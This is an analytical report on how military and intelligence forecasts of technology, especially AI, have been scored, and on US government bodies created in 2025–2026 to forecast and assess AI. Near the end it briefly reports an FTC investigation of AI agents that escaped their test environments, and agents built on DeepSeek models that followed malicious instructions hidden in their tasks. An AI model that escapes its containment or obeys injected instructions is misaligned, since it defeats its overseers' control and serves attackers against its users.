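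The plan correctly predicted the direction of the technology but expected it too soon, by decades for the vehicle. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a self-driving vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert, and the best entry drove about 7 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year. In 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some American and Chinese cities, but most vehicles still need a driver, and rough country is still harder for self-driving vehicles than city streets.

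### The claim that a logistics planner repaid the investment

The best-known defense of DARPA's spending on AI concerns a program called DART, which helped American planners move troops and equipment to the Persian Gulf before and during the 1991 war. Planners had to decide which people and cargo would travel on which ships and aircraft, and in what order. DART could handle up to 50,000 items at a time and produce a plan in hours, where older methods would have taken weeks. DARPA later said that DART alone had more than repaid its thirty years of investment in AI.

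Nobody doubts that DART was useful, but the claim about its savings is hard to check because it came from the agency that had made the investment and depends on what the planners would otherwise have done. They might have spent weeks on an equally good plan, costing only their salaries, or sent half-empty ships at far greater cost. To repay even the extra $1 billion for Strategic Computing, DART would have had to save about 1.6 percent of the roughly $61 billion that the war cost. That is possible, but a lot for a scheduling tool that arrived after the deployment had begun.

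DART also used ordinary databases and computer graphics, so its success was not due to AI alone. That success also does little to support the 1983 forecasts, because a transport scheduler was not among the three applications DARPA had used to win over the armed services.

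## What happens when forecasts are scored

DARPA never reported a final result for its 1983 goal of machine intelligence, and few other sponsors of Cold War forecasts checked them later. The speech targets of 1971 were an exception, and so were the CIA's Soviet estimates, which the agency reviewed in secret in 1989. The grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy looked for such checks when researching *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and found no sign that those who wrote or funded even the best-known long-range studies had ever scored them. Other researchers have since graded several collections of old forecasts, and American intelligence agencies have paid for a tournament that scored new ones.

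### Military forecasts for the year 2020

The most relevant study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, and Philip Perconti, its director. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an Army study and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

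A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, or if the system was on sale or in experimental use. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and each forecast received at least four grades. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually followed the prevailing view but gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable graders.

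The forecasts' average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computer networks, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons for targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50.

These scores probably overstate the forecasters' skill. Many of the forecasts were easy to get right, such as the one that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. American tank crews were already using computers to aim their guns in the Gulf War of 1991. Kott and Perconti did not compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that existing trends would continue, so nobody can tell how much skill a score of 0.76 required.

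They also removed the forecasters' doubts. They changed a statement that a weapon might be possible by 2020 if research went well into a statement that it would be available by then. O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length, but a guess he thought barely likely counted as much as one he was sure of. The graders knew what engineers had built by 2018, so they could easily read a vague statement in a way that made it true.

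The test was generous because a system could pass without being worth buying. The Snark, a winged missile that the Air Force kept in service for only about two years, would have passed. Kott and Perconti had good reason to separate technology from purchasing decisions, but a planner also needs to know about cost and usefulness.

Kott and Perconti acknowledged most of these problems. They thought the most serious was that they had not counted the technologies the forecasters missed. An earlier Army review that did consider omissions was harsher. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, asked senior Army scientists and engineers to grade a 1992 forecast covering 104 topics. The graders gave it about a C. They divided the topics fairly evenly among forecasts that were about right, too optimistic or wrong, and developments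 the study had missed. The biggest omission was the World Wide Web.

The leaders of the Army Research Laboratory, which had a budget of more than $1 billion a year, concluded that long-range forecasts were accurate enough to guide research spending. They had an interest in that conclusion, though this does not make it wrong. They repeated the figure of "76% or better" to a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), but the figure sounds less impressive to a reader who knows how the forecasts were tested.

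### Studies of technology forecasts in general

Studies with a stricter test have produced much lower scores. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, drew on about 300 forecasts that their company had analyzed for the Pentagon's research office. A forecast succeeded only if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38 percent of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of the longer-range forecasts did.

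Carie Mullins, a member of that team, later applied the same test to forecasts about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins could check 435 forecasts of ten years or more, and 35 percent of them succeeded. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. The test may partly explain this, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

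Only 11 of 61 forecasts from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 Delphi study at RAND succeeded. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for expert opinion. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from that study, so the 16 percent figure mainly reflects how one group of experts performed.

Whether the forecast of "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses counts as correct depends on how the grader interprets it. Vaccines against particular diseases already existed when the forecast was made, while a single vaccine against everything still does not exist.

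| Study | Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare, 20 to 30 years ahead | A working system exists by the date | 0.76 on average |
| Lyons and colleagues | 104 topics, about 15 years ahead | Grades from Army experts | About a C |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than 10 years ahead | Event happens near the date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Event happens near the date | 35% |

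Much of the difference between 76 percent and 14 percent comes from how the studies define a correct forecast. Suppose an engineer predicted in 1995 that a certain sensor would exist in 2020, and a company built it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the sensor came too early. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Defense planners often need the date, because an engine that arrives ten years late is no use for an aircraft designed around it.

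The studies are more consistent about which subjects are easier to forecast. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) covers 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications. Albright suggested that forecasters had a trend to follow because computers were already becoming cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate in 1967. DARPA's 1983 plan fits this explanation, because its forecast of computing speed came true and its forecasts of machine vision did not.

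### The Brier score

None of these studies could measure whether the forecasters had the right amount of confidence, because hardly any of the original forecasts gave probabilities. When forecasts do, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

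Suppose two analysts forecast whether each of four new missiles will fly by the end of the year.

| Missile | Flew? | First analyst | Squared error | Second analyst | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| C | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| D | No | 30% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.09 | | 0.20 |

The second analyst was closer on three missiles out of four but has the worse score, because being confidently wrong is expensive.

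The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an analyst believes that the probability of an event is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. An Air Force officer who thought a large Soviet missile force was 20 percent likely, but reported 60 percent to help the budget, would worsen his expected score by 0.16, though he might accept that in return for more bombers.

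### The intelligence agencies' tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. IARPA wanted better ways to collect and combine analysts' judgments. Five university and industry teams recruited their own forecasters and submitted probabilities every day on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. IARPA asked about 500 questions and compared the teams with a control group.

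The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania. About 2,800 volunteers took part in its first year. To measure what helped, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without a short course in probability. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and it improved scores by roughly 10 percent. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the combined judgment of people working separately by about the same margin, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

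After the first year, the researchers put the best 2 percent of their forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. These 60 people kept doing well in later years, so their first results were not mainly luck. *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*, published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says that their forecasts were almost as good as those of an algorithm that combined their forecasts with those of 1,200 other people.

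AI Impacts quotes the project's margin over the control group as 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. A 60 percent margin means that if the control group's Brier score were 0.30, the project's would be 0.12. After two years IARPA dropped the other teams.

A flaw in IARPA's scoring gave forecasters a reason to state probabilities that were slightly too high. IARPA averaged each question's score over the days it was open, and a question closed as soon as the event happened. Each day therefore counted for a tenth of the question's score if the event happened on the tenth day, but for much less if it never happened and the question stayed open for months.

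### The dispute about analysts with secret information

A popular account of the tournament simplifies a real comparison. In this account, which Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* repeats, amateurs with internet access beat professional analysts with secret information by 30 percent.

The intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market, in which analysts with security clearances traded on events and the price served as a probability. IARPA compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, and the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate. But two executives of the Good Judgment company, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later clarified that this method used thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. Nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts.

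*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of the evidence by the research consultancy Arb, concluded that much of the advantage came from how the project combined its forecasts. The winning algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average toward 0 or 100 percent, whichever was closer. For example, a weighted average of 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3, and squaring those odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. This adjustment can make sense when forecasters have different evidence, because each is more cautious than someone with all of it would be.

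In Arb's like-for-like comparison, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse. The researchers had also picked the best algorithm after seeing the results, although they said several others came within 2 percent of it.

The analysts' market was also a weak test of expertise, because few people traded in it and those who did may have bet casually on questions outside their fields. The evidence shows that outsiders without classified information could at least match the agencies' market on short-term questions, but not that superforecasters beat experts. Even so, the result was embarrassing for agencies that spent tens of billions of dollars a year.

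### The method inside government

The American agencies did not widely adopt the tournament's methods. IARPA continued to fund forecasting research and commissioned *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016), a review of what other departments were doing. In December 2019 a CIA analyst writing as "Bobby W." was still urging the agencies to study what made superforecasters good. The agencies closed their prediction market in 2020.

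A prediction market works best with many traders, but secrecy keeps most people out. Analysts also had little reason to take part, since their careers depended on written reports. And a public score can embarrass a senior official who is less accurate than a junior one.

In Britain, Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, recommended Tetlock's work over political pundits in February 2020. That April, the Cabinet Office's intelligence assessment staff opened Cosmic Bazaar, an internal website where officials from many departments forecast events and received scores. About 1,300 people used it in the first year. There is little public evidence of whether its forecasts changed any decision.

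### Short questions and long plans

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within one to six months, while the Air Force's broad forecasts looked ten to thirty years ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome about a year before a question closed, though superforecasters did much better. In an earlier study, Tetlock had found that experts' accuracy declined toward chance at about five years. People who cite that study often overstate the decline, but the study gives no reason to expect good forecasts at twenty years.

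Short-term questions can test the assumptions behind a long-term forecast. In 1959, the low number of Soviet missile tests helped the Hyland panel see that there was no crash program. But the panel still made a large error on the more important question of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would soon have, which it thought might be hundreds.

An average score also treats all questions as equally important. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 possible surprise attacks a 5 percent chance, and one of them happens. The analyst's Brier score is about 0.01, which is excellent, but the country was not ready for the attack. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report for Pentagon sponsors, argued that accuracy was not the best measure of a technology forecast, partly because nobody can know it when the forecast is made. Sponsors do have to wait to learn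 whether a forecast was accurate, but if they never check, they will not learn whom to trust next time.

### Recent forecasts of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a leading researcher, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

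| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' squared error was about 0.95, close to the worst possible. The same rapid improvement in language models caused all four of these errors, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones.

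The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than there was. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Kott and Perconti had also found physical technologies harder to forecast than information technologies. But in AI, having a trend to follow did not help people who expected the trend to slow down.

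Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to what people believed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a government cannot assume that the best short-term forecasters are right about the long-term danger.

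Forecasts of more advanced AI have not come due, but forecasters have revised them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its "AI 2027" scenario, publishes its dates several times a year. In late 2025, it moved them later. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved one date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date is his median estimate for when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

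A later update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier, but the "Q3.5 Timelines Update," published on November 10, 2026, moved them much further. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed the work. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent. In the update, they also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

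A revision is weaker evidence than a score. It shows that the group now thinks its earlier forecast was too slow, but the new one could be too fast, as DARPA's was in 1983. The group also campaigns for AI regulation, and early dates make its case more urgent. But in 2025 it was willing to move its dates later, and it publishes them in a form that anyone can check. If no AI can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work, that will count against the November forecast.

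## The new government units that forecast AI and assess its threats

Several American bodies took on the job of forecasting AI or assessing its threats in 2025 and 2026. One is a Pentagon committee that Congress created to study forecasts like the AI Futures Project's prediction about automated researchers. The law dissolves the committee at the end of 2027, when anyone will be able to check whether that prediction was right. Britain and the United States also have institutes that mainly test existing AI models.

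### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in December 2025, nine months after Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment. The text of the provision, part of the annual defense authorization act, is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A Republican senator, Rounds (2025), in *S. 2604*, had proposed a similar committee the previous July. He wanted to name it after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. The final law dropped AGI from the name but kept it in the committee's duties:

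1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach AGI.
2. Analyze the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and other technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and new chip designs.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to develop AGI.
4. Analyze how advanced AI would affect military networks, training and commanders.
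5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with ways for people to override it and an estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure it needs.
6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and propose ways to counter it.

The committee therefore has to produce a technology forecast, a threat estimate and the beginnings of a budget. During the Cold War, the Pentagon often got these from separate groups.

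The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. The other 11 named members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the department's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget. Most of them command forces, buy weapons or allocate money, so the people who study the forecast could also act on it quickly. The law does not require the committee to include any outside scientists, but the secretary may add members, including representatives of "innovation centers," who could come from universities or companies.

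Section 1535 also sets few requirements for the forecast. It does not specify who should predict the path to AGI or how many years ahead they should look. The committee could ask experts for dates and probabilities, or summarize what AI companies and outside groups have already published. Even a paragraph stating that progress might be slow, steady or fast would probably satisfy the law. The section does not require probabilities, a record of members' disagreements, or a comparison of the forecasts with later events.

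Section 1535 does not define AGI, although the choice of definition could change the forecast by years. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes IBM's description of AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task." By that standard, one persistent weakness would postpone AGI. A later proposal in Congress required only expert performance across a wide variety of fields, and leading AI models already perform at expert level in some fields. RAND's automation panel had a similar problem in 1964, until the organizers replaced a vague question about intelligence with one about IQ tests.

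The deputy secretary must send Congress a report on the committee's findings by January 31, 2027. The department has to publish everything except any classified annex, so outsiders should see some of the committee's reasoning soon after Congress does. By contrast, the intelligence estimates behind the missile gap stayed secret for decades.

### The committee's first year

Hegseth had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, and its members must meet at least once every three months. *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public evidence as of June 30 that he had set it up or that it had met. In early December, eight weeks before the report was due, there was still no public sign of a meeting, a forecast or any other document. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's meetings, so the committee may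 have been working without public notice.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that even if the committee keeps to its schedule, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget. Its members have demanding jobs, so they may leave the report to subordinates, who would find it harder to settle disagreements between the services. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such committees can become a "box-checking exercise," but they also argue that such a senior committee could make the department prepare for a problem it might otherwise neglect, and that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

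By law, the committee will continue for 11 months after its report is due. It could use that time to update its forecasts and put its policies into practice, but the law sets no deadlines for this period.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to give the committee more exact questions in a March 3 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks asked how accurately the department could estimate the gap between Chinese and American AI, and how well it could predict a Chinese model's abilities before its release. He asked whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country a lasting lead. He also asked whether the United States could detect advanced AI in a secret Chinese data center, and what signs it should look for, such as power use, cooling equipment and chip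 shipments.

Analysts could test some of their answers within months by comparing each new Chinese model's abilities with what they had predicted. The question about secret data centers is much harder, because analysts who found none would still have to judge how likely they were to have missed one. Team B got that kind of judgment wrong when it assessed submarine detection.

Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by early May. On May 14 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who has a seat on the committee, testified before a House subcommittee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described the department's AI programs at length but did not mention the committee or AGI. He reported that the Pentagon's main platform for commercial AI models had more than 1.2 million users and outlined plans for computing centers that would each use more than 100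 megawatts.

To argue for this investment, Stanley cited an estimate that the Chinese state had put $150 billion to $300 billion into energy and computing for AI, compared with "tens of billions" in coordinated federal investment in the United States. This comparison leaves out private companies, which he had said earlier in the statement spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. A fair comparison would count public and private spending in both countries, and might well put the United States ahead.

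The committee has to advise Hegseth on the risks of advanced AI, but he took a position on them before it was due to exist. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which he told the department that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

A separate Pentagon team must set standards for AI models that the department uses or wants to buy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing them, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Companies will probably have released several new generations of models by then. The department may also struggle to find staff.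 Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO findings that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

### The proposed cell to track Chinese AI

Some members of Congress wanted a permanent staff to do part of this work. In August 2025 the House Rules Committee (2025) received a proposal for a Pentagon office that would study advanced AI and consult its developers.

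In June 2026, Harrigan (2026), a Republican representative from North Carolina, proposed a more detailed plan in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, together with a cell of analysts to monitor progress toward AGI in China and other adversaries. The analysts would receive secret reports from the CIA and other intelligence agencies and write a classified assessment at least once a year. They would also keep a database of China's military AI programs that lists the people and suppliers involved and estimates when each capability would be ready.

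The plan would also have had the chief AI officer run a secret research program to counter adversaries' AI and study whether the Pentagon should lead a large, centralized project to build AGI. If the analysts had given a high estimate of Chinese progress, it would have strengthened the case for both the program and the project, much as a high estimate of Soviet bombers strengthened the case for Air Force fighters.

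Harrigan was stricter about staff and results than Congress had been with the steering committee. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The chief AI officer would have to set measurable benchmarks and explain to Congress each year why the office had missed any of them. The benchmarks would cover the office's duties, but nothing in the text requires anyone to check whether its forecasts were accurate. The analysts could meet a benchmark by delivering a forecast on time, even if it turned out to be badly wrong.

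In July 2026 the cell was still a proposal. The House passed its version of the next defense act on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, but MeriTalk reported that the Senate's version was stalled. Both chambers have to agree on a final text before the proposal can become law.

### The 2026 threat assessment

American intelligence agencies already publish a yearly assessment of foreign threats, as the law requires. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with the other agencies, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The latest, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), appeared in March and deals mainly with the following year.

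The section on AI is less than two pages long. ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor of the United States. It describes how armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in recent conflicts, and warns that people must keep control of the machines. The agencies also judge that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030, but they do not say how likely China is to succeed.

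The section does not mention AGI, estimate the gap between Chinese and American models, or forecast what AI will be able to do by any date. It also does not use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly," which express confidence elsewhere in the assessment. The one-year focus may explain some of this, but the agencies did project that the number of missiles able to strike the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

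Analysts can count missiles and factories, but they have no single unit for measuring a country's AI. Even so, outsiders would find the missile projection difficult to check in 2035, because the public text does not give separate figures for each country or type of missile. The text also does not show whether any agency disagreed, whereas the secret estimates of Soviet missiles recorded such disagreements.

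Reviewers praised the assessment's attention to AI but noted gaps. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme and notes that the assessment omits disinformation. The National Interest (2026) found the assessment sharper than the intelligence analysis in the administration's own strategy documents, but criticized it for hedging on some of the most urgent threats, including current cyber operations and a crisis over Taiwan.

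### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The White House presented it together with an accord between the government and AI companies. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

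The accord is one page long and contains no penalties or timeline. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

On October 4 Trump named the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. According to Stan, it has no budget or legal authority of its own and answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

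The task force must also write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It has 120 days to do so, and its other members include the vice president, the defense secretary and the Treasury secretary (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Counted from October 4, the deadline falls on February 1, 2027, one day after the steering committee's. Michael belongs to both bodies, because his Pentagon post gives him a seat on the steering committee.

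Clayton's office is responsible for the annual threat assessment, and he also leads AI policy for the White House, two roles that presidents have usually kept apart. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the White House job as covering broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy. The arrangement could bring intelligence to the president faster, but the analysts who assess foreign AI now work for an official whose policies their findings may support or undermine. There is no evidence that Clayton has tried to change their findings.

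Ferguson is in an awkward position too, because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit AI evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation may make him more skeptical of what these organizations say, but it may also make them less willing to tell him about their problems.

The new vocabulary may make future forecasts harder to compare. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while the order uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Readers in ten years will need to know about the order to understand a claim that the Pentagon had "super intelligence" in 2026.

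### Institutes that test existing AI

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests what AI models can do. For example, it builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and checks whether a model can break into them without human help.

The meaning of such a test depends heavily on its conditions. If testers remove the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, and no human defenders try to stop the model, a success shows only what the model could do against an unattended network, and a company with alert defenders might resist it better.

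The number of runs also matters. A model that succeeds in ten out of ten runs could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 74 percent, because a model with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was also called an AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. That September it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models and found that the DeepSeek models performed worse on most tests. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed malicious instructions hidden in their tasks 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American models.

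The center belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so a result that favored American companies suited the department's mission. But the center published its measurements, and other researchers could repeat much of the work because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

Measurements like these can be evidence for a forecast, but they are not forecasts. If an institute repeats a hacking test on each new model, an official can see how quickly AI has improved but still has to judge whether it will keep improving at that rate. Banks wanted American testing to address such questions earlier. In June he asked the administration to consider, in any voluntary testing of the most advanced models, whether AI could improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

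The International AI Safety Report is the main international assessment of published research on what AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. That edition describes several ways AI might develop by 2030, from a slowdown to a rapid acceleration, but gives no probabilities. It also describes disagreements among researchers and makes no policy recommendations.

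### How the units compare

The table includes the proposed cell as Harrigan designed it.

| Unit | Who sits on it | Who pays | Who acts on the result | Forecasts with probabilities | Dissent recorded | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | 13 senior Pentagon officials and officers, plus anyone the secretary adds | Pentagon, with no separate budget | The members themselves, and Congress | Not required | Not required | Not required |
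| Proposed cell on adversaries' AI | Analysts under the Pentagon's chief AI officer | Pentagon | Pentagon and Congress | Not required, and assessments would be secret | Not required | Not required |
| Annual threat assessment | National Intelligence Council, with the other agencies | Intelligence agencies | President, armed forces and Congress | None for AI | None in the AI section | No published scores |
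| Super Intelligence Force | Four leaders and other senior officials | No budget of its own | President and federal agencies | None announced | No procedure announced | No plan announced |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | British government | British officials and AI companies | Mainly measures existing models | Not a panel | Others can repeat some tests |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department staff | US government | Federal agencies and AI companies | Mainly measures existing models | Not a panel | Others can repeat some tests |
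| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | British government provides the secretariat | Governments that choose to use it | Scenarios without probabilities | Describes disagreements among researchers | No published scores |

### The case for the units

The main argument for the new units is that a government should prepare for very capable AI before it arrives. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomes the steering committee because it will require senior defense leaders to follow progress toward AGI at home and abroad. ARI has an interest in praising the law, since it says it helped shape both the House and Senate versions. But preparing makes sense even to someone who doubts that AGI is close, because the committee costs very little and new computing centers, security rules and training programs can take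 years.

Banks also argued in his letter that DeepSeek had "caught much of our national security community by surprise" in 2025, and that the department should prepare for both rapid and slow progress because nobody knows which will happen. This is a better argument for having analysts follow Chinese AI closely than for having them predict the date of AGI. Better information about Chinese laboratories might have prevented the surprise, while the forecasters who answered questions about AI in 2022 badly underestimated its progress even when they had a trend to follow.

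Supporters can also point out that AI changes too quickly for an occasional study. A committee that meets every three months can revise its view after each important model is released, which the Air Force could not do with forecasts ten years apart. The steering committee may not work this way, since it is required to produce only one report.

### Dependence on AI companies

The government needs AI companies' help because they build the most capable models and know the most about them. Stanley told Congress that leading AI laboratories had raised more than $120 billion in 2025, and concluded that the Pentagon should use commercial AI instead of trying to compete with it. Companies also often finish training a model months before they release it, so officials who rely on public information may be assessing older models. They need the companies' cooperation to learn about unreleased ones.

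Harrigan proposed an exchange program to keep Pentagon staff's knowledge of AI current. Staff would have worked at leading AI companies for at least 90 days at a time, and the department would have recruited people from industry. Officials would also have studied the companies' own frameworks for managing risk. The exchanges would probably have made staff better informed, but some might have hoped to return to the same companies for a much higher salary. The plan's text includes no rule to keep staff from assessing a company where they recently worked.

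It is hard to predict which way the companies would bias a forecast. A company raising money may want investors and officials to believe that AGI is close. It may also want regulators to believe that its current models are safe, or Congress to believe that China will win if the government slows American companies down. Officials therefore cannot correct for the company's interest simply by making every forecast date later.

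The companies also sell AI to the Pentagon, which had a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026. A conflict like this could leave officials without access to a leading company's researchers just when they need its evidence.

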